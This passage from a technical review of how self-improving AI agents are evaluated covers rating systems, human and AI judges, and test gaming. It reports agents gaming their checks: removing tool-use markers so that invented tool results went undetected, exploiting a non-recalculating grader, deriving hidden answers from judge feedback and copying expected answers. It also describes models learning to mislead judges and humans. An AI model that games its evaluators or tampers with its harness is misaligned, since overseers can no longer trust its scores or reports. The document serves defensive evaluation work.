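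*Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee et al., 2025) applies the idea to instructions for a language model. Its system, DEEVO, starts with ten prompts. In each of five generations it pairs them at random, runs both prompts of a pair on the same task and has a model debate which response is better. It then uses the debate to combine the two prompts into a new one. On a customer-service dataset the final prompt reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for the best rival method, although DEEVO had no access to correct answers. Replacing the debate with a single verdict lowered accuracy to 74.1%.

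The loop as a whole worked, but the ratings are less convincing. Each prompt plays one match per generation, and at most five in total, so its rating is mostly luck. Nair and colleagues found correlations of only 0.137 and 0.156 between ratings and accuracy. They compared ratings with single right or wrong answers, which would keep the correlation low even if the ratings were good. Still, these results are little evidence that the top-rated prompt was the best one. The debates may have helped more by providing feedback on what to change than by determining which prompts survived.

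In *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, Bailey (2025) used a tournament after the run to check the outcome. Agents with different viewpoints discussed carbon markets for 45 rounds. Some could only store memories, while others could also rewrite the description of their outlook and priorities. Afterwards the agents all answered the same questions, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers in pairs, in random order. Bailey then ranked the conditions in three ways. One, AlphaRank, models a population that keeps switching to versions that do better against the current ones, and reports the share of time the population would spend on each version.

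| Condition, with o4-mini | Elo | Bradley-Terry (average = 1) | AlphaRank share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1094 | 0.52 | 0% |
| Memory | 1170 | 0.95 | 25% |
| Memory and web search | 1204 | 0.89 | 2% |
| Memory and self-editing | 1234 | 1.26 | 26% |
| Memory, self-editing and web search | 1278 | 1.38 | 47% |

All three methods rank the self-editing agents first, but Elo and Bradley-Terry disagree about the order of the other two conditions. Elo puts web search 34 points ahead of memory alone, while the Bradley-Terry figures amount to a lead of about 11 points for memory alone. Both gaps are too small to mean much without many games.

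The result also depends on the judge. Bailey had people judge a random fifth of the contests without knowing the conditions, and they agreed with GPT-4.1 in 80% of cases. AI judges have systematic biases that extra contests do not remove. If a judge prefers longer answers, the ranking will favor versions that write longer answers.

### Ratings that rise without improvement

In *Tournament of Prompts*, the average and highest ratings mostly rise over the five generations, and Nair and colleagues take this as a sign of better prompts. Some of the rise would happen even if every prompt were equally good. New prompts enter at 1000, prompts that lose fall below 1000, and the selection step removes low-rated ones, which raises the average of the survivors. The highest rating would also rise, because among ten equally good prompts, at least one will usually win four or more of its first five games,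 which adds about 40 points at K = 32.

Versions can also improve without their ratings rising. In a pool with fixed members, every point one player gains is a point another loses, so if all the versions improved equally, none of the ratings would change. A rating measures a version only against the versions it has played, and the developers need an outside opponent to find out whether the whole pool has become stronger or weaker.

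An agent can also raise its rating by making more attempts. Liu and colleagues prove that making n independent attempts and keeping the best gives a rating advantage of 400 × log₁₀(n/m) over an otherwise identical agent that makes m attempts. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the agent with n attempts wins with probability n/(n + m). An agent that makes ten attempts beats one that makes a single attempt in ten games out of eleven, and gains 400 points from the extra attempts alone. This assumes the agent can tell which of its attempts is best. The effect is relevant to self-modifying agents because the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent made several attempts at each task. A tournament should therefore give both versions the same number of attempts, or compare any gain with what extra attempts alone would bring.

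Liu and colleagues used the 400-point line to study four coding agents on 14 open-ended problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session. At first, several agents gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than that when results were pooled across problems, so starting a new session would have helped more than continuing the same one.

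### The choice of K and the order of matches

With K = 32 and opponents of similar strength, each new game reduces the influence of earlier results on the rating by about 5%, so a result loses half its influence after about 15 more games. Even after thousands of games, the rating of a player whose strength never changes keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 53 points, more than the 35-point gap that corresponds to a 55% win rate. With K = 8 the standard deviation falls to about 26 points, but a result takes about 60 games to lose half its influence, and a newcomer takes correspondingly longer to reach its proper rating.

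Discounting old results makes sense for human players, whose strength changes over the years, but a saved version of an agent stays the same, so its first game is as informative as its last. A developer who has kept all the results can fit a Bradley-Terry model at the end, which removes the dependence on K and match order. The developer can instead shuffle the games many times and average the resulting Elo ratings.

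With either method, ratings for new versions are unreliable because they are based on only a few games. DEEVO reserves places for new prompts in each generation, so they don't have to outrank established ones immediately. This protects good new prompts from early elimination, but it doesn't make their ratings more accurate.

### Can one number represent a cycle?

Tournament results can form a cycle, in which version A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Borthwick and colleagues list handling such cycles as one of Elo's advantages, while Bailey lists it as a known limitation. Elo gives each player a single rating, which forces all the players into one order.

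A small calculation supports Bailey. If all three versions start at 1500 and play one game per pairing in the order above, their ratings end at 1498.5, 1500.7 and 1500.8. Elo predicts roughly even games in all three pairings, although each pairing has a certain winner. Bradley-Terry does too, because each version has won half its games. Because the Bradley-Terry formula gives each agent only one ability number, it cannot preserve cycles, although Bailey writes that it does. AlphaRank can represent cycles because Bailey runs it on the table of results between pairs.

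The claim for Elo makes more sense for the cycles that Borthwick and colleagues describe, in which A beats B on one sample of tasks, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third. RoboPhD's agents do not interact, so each has a true average accuracy on the whole task pool, and the agents can be ranked by it. A cycle across samples comes from chance in which tasks were drawn. A rating that averages over many rounds will tend to smooth it out, so Elo does handle these cycles, but a plain average would too.

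Lasting cycles occur only in other settings, such as games, where a strategy can be strong against one opponent and weak against another. They can also occur when an inconsistent judge picks the winners, or when the version ahead on more criteria wins. For example, on three criteria, A could rank first, third and second, B second, first and third, and C third, second and first. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three criteria. The nine targets used by Chen and colleagues could produce a cycle in this way, although the four top-rated systems in the Claude Opus 5 runs did not form one.

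When there is a lasting cycle in which versions beat each other, ratings depend on which versions are in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and the archive contains A, C and eight near-copies of B. If every version plays every other once, A wins 7.3 of its 9 games on average, each copy of B wins 4.5, and C wins only 1.7. Any rating that follows the number of wins puts A first and C last, so a system that discards low-rated versions would remove the only one that usually beats A.

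Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), corrects for this. It finds a mix of versions that no single version beats on average, and rates each version by its results against that mix. Here the mix gives a third of the weight to A, a third to C and a third to the copies of B together. All the versions then tie, however many copies of B the archive contains.

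Nash averaging and AlphaRank both need a reliable result for every pair of versions. Twenty versions form 190 pairs, so playing 400 games per pair takes 76,000 games. Neither method decides which version to run when several are tied. In a cycle of three versions there may be no right answer, and the developers may do best to keep all three and choose according to the opponents they expect.

### Opponents that stay the same

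If a new version of a self-modifying agent has to beat only the current version, it can win by exploiting one of that version's mistakes. The next version may win the same way, and after several rounds the agent can be back where it started even though each version beat the one before. Testing against a fixed pool of opponents prevents this, because a version that has lost an old strength then loses games.

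Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, built such pools from a student programming competition, with 12 games and 1,920 archived programs. An AI agent writes a program to play one of the games, studies its matches and revises the program. The agent may play 128 practice matches against chosen opponents and request 16 evaluations against the entire pool. The opponents' ratings r_j never change. The new program's rating r is the solution of

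Σ p(r, r_j) + p(r, r̄) = (points scored) + ½,

where p is the expected score from the Elo formula, the sum runs over all games and r̄ is the pool's average rating. The extra terms add one imaginary draw against an average opponent, which keeps the rating finite for a program that wins every game.

Suppose a program plays ten games against an opponent rated 1400 and ten against one rated 1600, in a pool with an average of 1500, and wins 13 of the 20. The equation gives it a rating of about 1610, whether it won eight games against the weaker opponent and five against the stronger one, or three against the weaker and ten against the stronger. A frozen pool keeps ratings steady, but the ratings still don't show which opponents a program has trouble with.

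In the game Dorado, an agent using the GLM-5.3 model climbed from rank 41 to rank 2 in a pool of 323 programs. Two of its revisions would have dropped it to ranks 46 and 43, and each time it went back to its best version. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, reached first place in six of the 12 games.

The reported rating is the highest of up to 16 evaluations, all against opponents that also guided the revisions. Yang and colleagues say this rating does not measure performance against unfamiliar opponents. The whole pool is what would be called a selection set in benchmark testing. Developers could hold out some opponents, preferably whole families of related programs, since several entries in these pools come from the same contestants.

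Yang and colleagues also used three games to test which practice opponents help most. Playing only the four top-ranked programs gave the worst result in all three. They suggest this is because repeated mismatches provide little useful feedback. Letting the agent choose its opponents, or moving up gradually from rank 30, generally worked better. The finer differences are unreliable, because two sets of Pacman results with apparently identical settings give final ratings of 2097 and 2704.

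A frozen pool, like a benchmark suite, can measure improvement only up to a limit. These runs stop when the agent reaches first place, and measuring further improvement requires adding stronger opponents to the pool.

### Opponents that improve with the agent

*Digital Red Queen* (2026) evolves programs for Core War, a game in which two programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. In each round, a language model evolves a new program to beat those from earlier rounds, and the winner joins the opposition. Over the rounds, the programs became better against human-written programs that played no part in the run, an outside check that a closed pool lacks. Keeping a longer history of opponents also reduced the number of cycles. However, separate runs drifted towards similar behaviour, so the growing opposition made the programs more robust but not increasingly varied.

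This design requires more games as the run goes on, because the hundredth program has 99 predecessors to face. Developers can limit the number of games by having each candidate play only a sample of past versions, chosen to include different styles and any version that once beat the current champion. An acceptance rule could then require the candidate to win overall and not lose badly to any opponent in the sample. The rule would have to allow small losses, since some will occur by chance when there are many opponents and few games against each.

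An opponent that improves along with the agent keeps the test getting harder without anybody writing new tasks. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and always played an opponent about as strong as itself, so its games remained informative throughout training. No fixed set of Go problems could have covered that range of skill. Self-play works in Go because the rules determine the winner correctly at every level of play. When a language model picks the winner, the test stops getting harder once the model cannot tell the two versions' work apart.

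For the bug-fixing agent, the developers could set up a second agent that plants bugs in working programs. The planter scores when the fixer fails, and a repair counts as good if the program again passes the tests it passed before the bug was planted. As the fixer improves, the planter has to plant subtler bugs. But the planter earns points for any bug that is hard to fix, even one unlike anything a user would report, so the two agents could become very good at a contest that has little to do with the fixer's job. The developers would still need a held-out set of real bugs to check whether the fixer had become better at that job.

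## Review by human experts and by AI judges

A patch can pass every test and still leave a program worse. The bug-fixing agent might repair a crash by copying forty lines of code instead of calling the function that already contains them, so anyone who later changes those lines has to find both copies. It might also silence an error message that another team relies on. An experienced engineer often notices these problems within minutes, but few test suites check for them.

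Research needs review even more. An agent could report a method that beats its baseline by 5%, with numbers that anyone can reproduce. Running the code again wouldn't show whether the agent had tuned the baseline badly, which would make the result worthless, or whether somebody had already published the method.

### How to run a review

Suppose the developers want engineers to compare the candidate with the incumbent. They collect a patch from each version for each of 50 held-out bugs and mix in some patches by human programmers. They then remove anything that identifies the author and shuffle the order, so that the engineers cannot favour the new version, or people over machines. The engineers use a written rubric to answer the same questions about every patch, such as whether it fixes the cause of the bug, whether it affects anything else, and whether they would merge it (add it to the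 program).

Two engineers read each patch without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third settles any disagreements. The developers write down the decision rule before they see any verdicts, for example that the share of mergeable patches must rise by 10 points. Otherwise they could search the rubric for a question on which the candidate happened to do better.

The developers should report how often the engineers agreed, with an allowance for chance. Cohen's kappa makes this allowance:

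κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two engineers each accepted 70% of patches at random, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them. If they actually agree on 79%, their kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

For the census of self-improvement studies by Chen and colleagues, an AI assistant answered 30 questions about each study. Without seeing those answers, a person answered the same questions for a random sample of 30 studies and disagreed with the assistant on 177 of 900 answers. A third reader, who saw both answers in random order without knowing whose was whose, sided with the person 174 times. By that standard, about a fifth of the assistant's answers were wrong. Because only one reader settled the disagreements, some of those 174 decisions may reflect an interpretation that the two people shared.

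### Patches that pass the tests and fail the review

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human review. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches against a rubric covering five kinds of fault, and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

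Four of those 15 patches had passed all the tests. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting faults. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original programmer had spent on the whole task. These are rough guesses from a tiny sample, by people who do not maintain the projects. An improver could probably fix a fault like missing tests with one more line of instructions, but a loop that scores only test results would never reward that change.

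In the second study, by METR (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five language models and 47 by human programmers, without knowing who or what had written them. The projects had merged all the human patches years earlier, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR's averages imply that they accepted only about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers' reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or did not fix the bug at all.

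METR divides every acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted human patches, so a model whose patches they accept 34% of the time scores 50%. After this adjustment, the benchmark scores were still 24 points higher than the maintainers' scores on average. The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The gap is real, but this uncertainty alone means it could be anywhere from 16 to 30 points.

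The comparison between models matters most for an acceptance rule. On the 95 bugs in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 51 times and Claude Opus 4 passed them 60 times, yet the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Most of the extra passes were patches that worked but were badly written. A loop that accepted a new version because of nine extra passes could likewise end up with hardly any more mergeable patches. GPT-5 passed 61 times, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

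METR does not take this as a limit on what agents can do. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human programmers usually get. The newest model in the study also dates from 2025. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, so the real standard is higher in that respect.

The evidence on research results is more limited. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents unpublished research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. These authors knew the questions best, though they were not neutral, because they were judging alternatives to their own work. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete every technical step without producing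 a result an expert accepts.

### How far experts agree with each other

The maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had already merged. Some of these rejections may be due to standards changing since then, or to maintainers not having the automatic checks they normally see. METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human-written patches scored 80% or more. The maintainers seem to have disagreed with past decisions mainly over small remaining fixes.

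NeurIPS has tested the reliability of its reviewers twice by sending some papers to two committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021, they disagreed on 23% of 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) analyses the second experiment and estimates that a second round of reviewing would replace about half of the accepted papers. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would disagree on 37.5% of them, and a second round would replace three-quarters of the accepted papers. The reviewers therefore did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

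Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, followed up the papers from 2014 and found that reviewers' scores predicted later citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. If that holds for agents, developers can trust a panel more to reject a bad version than to choose between two good ones.

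Additional reviews help if the disagreement between reviewers is random, but they do not correct an opinion that all the reviewers share. If each reviewer accepts a good patch 68% of the time and reviewers err independently, a majority of three accepts it 76% of the time. If two reviewers both have to approve, the patch passes only 46% of the time.

### What it costs to review 80 candidates

The Darwin Gödel Machine tested 80 new agents in two weeks for about $22,000. Suppose two engineers had each reviewed ten patches from every agent, at 20 minutes a patch and $100 an hour, which are reasonable assumptions. Together they would spend 533 hours and cost about $53,000. Each engineer would need more than three hours per agent, so if they also had other work, they would finish roughly one agent a day. A loop that waited for each verdict would take 16 weeks.

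The verdicts would also be too noisy to use. If reviewers judge ten patches per version and the true share of mergeable patches rises from 40% to 50%, the standard error of the measured difference is about 22 points, more than twice the improvement. Disagreement between reviewers can add to this error.

A review at the end of the run is cheaper and more informative. The same two engineers could read 50 patches from the first version and 50 from the last in about 67 hours, for $6,700. If the whole run had raised the share of mergeable patches from 20% to 50%, the improvement would be obvious, because the sampling error would be only about 9 points. Expert review therefore usually belongs at the end of a run, or at a release gate where somebody decides whether users will get the new version. The drawback is that the experts don't guide the loop while it runs, so it may produce code that nobody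 wants to merge for 80 rounds.

More money would not solve every problem with human review. Yang and colleagues point out that when a model approaches or exceeds human ability in a field, human feedback may no longer contain enough information to improve it. Human reviews of a software patch's readability will probably remain useful for some time, because they partly measure how hard the patch is for a person to read.

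### AI judges and their biases

An AI judge could do the same 1,600 readings in an afternoon for $80, at five cents each. It can apply a rubric to every candidate in every round without tiring, but it is prone to bias.

Chen and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that language models are influenced by the order in which they see two answers, and favour longer answers and their own. Order bias is easy to measure and correct. Suppose a judge, shown two equally good patches, picks the one it sees first 60% of the time. If the system always shows the candidate first, a candidate that is no better than its rival wins 60% of its comparisons, which looks like an Elo lead of 70 points. Showing each pair in both orders, and counting a win only when the verdict stays the same, removes most of this bias but doubles the number of judgements.

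Developers can test an AI judge for length bias by padding some patches with needless comments and checking whether their scores rise. A judge's bias toward its own work is harder to remove, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that it persists even when the rubric is objective. The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its scores, so developers should settle the wording before the run.

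Calibration compares the judge with experts on cases that the experts have already labelled. Suppose engineers have labelled 200 patches, of which 80 are good. The judge accepts 72 of the good patches (90%) and 36 of the 120 bad ones (30%). If it accepts 54% of the incumbent's patches, the developers can estimate the true share of good ones as

(acceptance rate − bad patches accepted) / (good patches accepted − bad patches accepted) = (0.54 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 40%.

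A candidate with an acceptance rate of 60% would have 50% good patches, so a 6-point lead in acceptance rate corresponds to a real lead of 10 points. This correction works only while the judge's two error rates stay the same. If a new version produces bad patches that look better, the judge might accept 50% of them instead of 30%. With 40% good patches, as before, the acceptance rate would rise to 66% and the formula would give 60% good patches, a false gain of 20 points caused by the bad patches' better appearance.

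### A judge that accepted more and more wrong answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several answers to each school mathematics problem and then judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made the model more likely to give the kind of answer it had accepted. A hidden check compared its final answers with the correct ones but never influenced the training.

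After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of answers on 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while true accuracy went from 21% to 20%. Applying the formula above with a calibration from before the training gives the correct accuracy of 21% for the original model, but roughly 90% for the trained one.

In a control run, Zhou rewarded answers for being correct instead of for winning the judge's approval, and the gap did not grow. The growth therefore came from rewarding approval, not from the training method. In the run that rewarded approval, wrong answers became more convincing and shorter on average, so a check for padding would have missed them.

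A judge from the same model family as the improver is likely to share its errors, because both were trained on similar data by similar methods. It will therefore often accept the improver's faulty steps. Zhou showed the answers from one of the training runs to other judges, with the following results.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
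| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Three families, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

The rate rose by 20 to 26 points for the Qwen judges and by 9 and 15 points for the two others. A judge from another family is therefore somewhat harder to fool, but this is no guarantee, since Gemma accepted more wrong answers than any other judge. More than half of the wrong answers still passed when all three families had to agree. When Zhou used that unanimous verdict as the training reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges, and they accepted 73% of its wrong answers.

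Chen and colleagues describe the consequence for measured gains with a simple model. Let b be the amount by which the judge overrates a version, and let λ be the share of that bias that a second evaluator has in common with the judge. The second evaluator then overstates the gain, on average, by

λ × (b of the final version − b of the first version).

Suppose a run raises true quality by 2 points and the judge's overrating by 10, so the judge's score rises by 12. The score from a judge of another family that shares 60% of the overrating (λ = 0.6) rises by 8, and the score from an expert whose errors are unrelated to the first judge's rises by 2. Developers can estimate λ only by comparing the judges with such an expert or with a reliable test. Of the 25 self-improvement studies in the census that involve at least some open-ended work, only one relied on human raters alone for its final evaluation.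 Another 15 mixed several kinds of evaluator, four used only a model, and five reported no evaluation beyond the tasks used in development.

Zhou's experiment is a severe case. The answer format left the model little room to reason, which kept its accuracy low, and acceptance can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. In a test where the model could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only about 9 points. An agent that mostly succeeds therefore has less to gain from fooling its judge, but self-modification is usually aimed at tasks the agent still fails. When a Gemma model replaced Qwen, the effect appeared in three of five training runs.

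The effect can occur without training, which matters for systems that change only a harness. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and kept the one its own judge rated highest. The judge's acceptance rate then exceeded the pass rate on hidden tests by 59 points, up from 20 with a single program, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

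### Making the judge answer first

The same small model could solve 93% of the mathematics problems when it worked on them itself. It failed as a judge because it judged the proposed answer by whether it seemed right. Telling it to recompute the answer and reject when unsure made little difference, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout.

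Zhou also used a judge of this kind as the training reward, this time hiding the proposed answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented a false gain, but the trained model's accuracy did not rise.

The method works only if the judge can do the task. On the programming problems, having the judge answer first cut the excess from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but made things slightly worse for one with 1.7 billion, whose own programs were mostly wrong. The same limit would apply if an agent became more capable than its judge. Zhou's method also needs final answers that a program can compare exactly, and leaves open-ended tasks for later research. For the bug-fixing agent, developers could try having the judge write its own diagnosis of the bug, and a test for it, before it sees the patch.

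Good writing can mislead people as well. Zhou cites work by Sharma and colleagues (2023) in which both people and models sometimes preferred a convincing answer to a correct one. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to check the results. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions on a long text and 18 for programs. Something similar could happen with a self-modifying agent whose changes need a reviewer's approval, because a confident explanation may raise the acceptance rate with less work than a better patch. Reviewers can reduce the risk by reading and running the code before they read the agent's account of it.

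### Human approval of each accepted change

In a release gate, a person decides once whether to release the finished version. A stricter arrangement applies to every change: after the automatic rule accepts it, a person must approve it before the agent runs with it.

Fan, He and colleagues ask for this at the end of their November 2026 preprint, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model access to its own weights. The model wrote short programs that changed some of the weights directly, without training, and compared the edited and unedited versions on mathematics problems. In the main experiment, the system also tested each proposed edit once on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. Over eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 held-out problems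 from 57.2% to 63.8%.

No person approved these edits. Fan and colleagues argue that future systems of this kind should evaluate every new model for safety as well as for the task, and that a person should approve the model before anyone uses it. They note that each edit is a program that a person can read and undo. But reading an edit reveals little about its effects. The best edit raised one internal setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and nobody could tell from that line how it changes the model's behaviour outside mathematics, such as its answers to dangerous requests. An approver would need test results on those other behaviours, and the reliability of the approval would depend largely on the quality of those tests.

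A reviewer's approval adds most when a change has effects that the automatic rule doesn't measure. For example, only a reviewer is likely to object to a change that makes the agent delete its logs or ask for wider access to a user's files. Approval adds less when a change clearly lowers a measured score. A smaller model in the same study, with 9 billion parameters, submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. A person would have stopped that edit, but so would the simplest test.

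An approver also rejects good changes. In the earlier example, a lenient rule accepts six changes that each add 3 points and six that each subtract 2, for a net gain of 6 points. If an approver passes 68% of the good changes, as METR's maintainers did, and stops half of the harmful ones, the net gain is almost the same, at 6.2 points. If each harmful change instead subtracted 4 points, the rule would lose 6 points without an approver and roughly break even with one. The case for approval therefore depends on the chance of serious harm, much like the case for strict statistical tests.

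The delay depends on how many changes reach the approver. About 41 of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 new agents entered the archive. If each had waited one working day for approval, a two-week run would have taken more than eight weeks longer. In the Covertype experiment with 2,000 cases, REUSE accepted only about three changes in 200 rounds, so a person could have studied each for a day. A strict automatic rule makes careful approval practical because it leaves fewer changes to review. It also filters out many changes that scored well by chance, which would otherwise soon lead the approver to approve changes out of habit.

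The loop does not always have to stop and wait for human review. In the sessions run by Fan and colleagues, the model started from its original weights each time, so a person could have reviewed one edit while the next session ran. In a loop where each version builds on the last, the developers can let the search continue in an isolated test environment and require approval only before a version leaves it. If the approver rejects a change from five rounds ago, they have to discard or repeat those five rounds. This is reasonable as long as rejections are rare and the isolation holds.

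## Stopping the agent from gaming its tests

Suppose 2% of an improver's changes happen to exploit a fault in the test and gain 20 points, while a typical real improvement gains 2. Over 80 rounds, there is an 80% chance of at least one exploit, and the version that contains it will probably have the highest score. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a loop that selects changes by their score also favors changes that exploit faults in the scoring. Statistical acceptance rules do not help, because they screen out gains due to luck, and an exploit raises the score on every test.

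An agent that cheats on one task gets one undeserved pass, but if a self-modifying agent builds the cheat into its harness, it and every version descended from it can cheat on every later task. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats this as a different problem from ordinary cheating because the faults can compound. The exploit also hinders real progress. A candidate without the exploit, bred from an older version, would have to gain 20 points just to catch up, and removing the exploit from the current version would look like a serious regression.

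A faulty evaluator can do lasting damage even if no agent exploits it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes simulated robot runs in which an agent explored on its own. In one run, the agent saved its own program for checking success, and 91% of the 699 later attempts that the program passed had actually failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for sibling runs without the program. These runs are too few to prove that the program caused the difference, but an agent is unlikely to learn from failures that it records as successes.

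### Flawed tests, leaked answers and altered evaluators

An agent can exploit a flawed test without breaking any rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a change that raised a defect-finding agent's score only by matching the AI judge's phrasing. The agent identified defects no more precisely than before.

In other runs described in the same paper, agents repeatedly copied the expected answers from the results of earlier evaluations, which were still in a workspace they could read. The developers noticed because the agents passed a broken case, included by accident, that no agent could pass legitimately. Developers could deliberately add a few such cases to a test suite. Passing one would be strong evidence of copying, but these cases would not catch an agent that games the test in some other way.

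An agent can also alter the evaluator or the information that reaches it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that has to grasp an object. The robot could change the evaluator by editing the program that checks the grasp, or change only the evaluator's input by moving the camera so that a slipping grasp is out of view. Write-protecting the program would prevent the edit but not the camera movement.

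### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce false claims of tool use. The language model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as plain text, without running anything, when its input became very long. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the harness wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers then appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version attempted three tasks. For each task, it earned one point if the log contained no invented tool use, and a second point if it also used tools in every call to the model.

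In 150 rounds, the best honest version averaged 1.67. Another version reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the check would find nothing even if the model was still inventing results.

This was visible in the code change but not in the perfect score. The archive keeps every version's modifications, and this version replaced the markers with a new log format. A hurried reviewer might have approved the change, because its comments describe it as a switch to structured records.

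Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself. They report that the agent gamed its tests more often when it could see these functions. But the agent could still edit the harness code that wrote the markers. If a program outside the agent had kept its own record of tool calls, removing the markers would not have erased the evidence.

### A spreadsheet grader that did not recalculate

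*EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) describes a system that rewrites an agent's skills, the instruction files it opens when a task calls for them. An earlier version worked on a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks whose grader compared the values stored beside the formulas with the expected ones, but never recalculated the formulas. The system discovered this and wrote a skill with instructions to correct the formulas without recalculating them.

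The new version uses a grader that recalculates every formula. It also fixes which tasks are for training, validation and testing before the improver writes its first skill. The improver's machine receives only the training tasks, the agent's attempts at them and the scores, so the improver cannot read validation or test material. A separate agent prepares the task lists, because an improver that controlled them could raise its score by dropping failed tasks.

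With the skills from one run, the agent passed 126 of 312 held-out attempts, compared with 81 without skills. After two rounds of rewriting, it passed all three attempts on 36 of the 57 training tasks, up from 10, but on only 10 of the 57 validation tasks, up from 5. The improver could read the expected answers to the training tasks, so some overfitting was likely, and the smaller gain on the validation tasks shows it.

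Hiding those tasks would not have prevented the original exploit. The improver could find the grader's fault from the training tasks alone, and the skill would probably have raised the held-out score too, since the same grader would have marked those tasks. Huang and colleagues make the general point that isolation can work as designed while a flawed grader misdirects the improver.

### What the EdgeBench audit found

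*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audits a ByteDance benchmark of 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours. The agents improve a solution rather than their own code, but they submit it to a judge many times, so they too can adapt to the judge's faults. The table shows four cases from the benchmark's development. The team revised or excluded the affected tasks, so the published results do not include these scores.

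| Task | Fault in the evaluation | Score obtained | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a fluid's flow | The judge reported the error on every hidden case | 1.000 | 0.165, best submission with a physics model |
| Controlling a walking robot | The judge reused one random seed | 301.5 | About 12, average over 100 episodes |
| Playing a dungeon game | The best of many submissions counted | 1,501 | 484, average of the same agent's submissions |
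| Program synthesis | The cheating check skipped one folder | 0.980 | 0.121, best submission by the intended method |

The walking controller had adapted to the single episode the judge always ran, and it mostly failed on others. The judge for such tasks now uses several hidden seeds, so a controller has to handle different episodes.

In the fluid task, the agent never saw the answers, but it could work them out from the feedback. The absolute error of one guess leaves only two possible values for a hidden number, and a second guess usually shows which is right. After more than 400 submissions, the agent had a table of answers and did not need to use any physics. The fix was to combine or reduce the feedback and limit the number of submissions.

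In the dungeon game, the agent removed a fixed seed so that its results would vary more, then benefited from the luckiest of 311 submissions. Averaging scores over hidden seeds removes most of that advantage. The team also extended its checks to cover the skipped folder and every other place where an agent can write files.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these controls reduce the opportunities for gaming they found but do not rule out every attack. Someone had to read the agents' logs to find the four faults, and a new task may have a fault nobody has seen yet.

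### How to count a cheated attempt

Even if developers detect every cheated attempt, they still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this decision in June, when it wanted to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids as cheating.

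| Treatment of cheated attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
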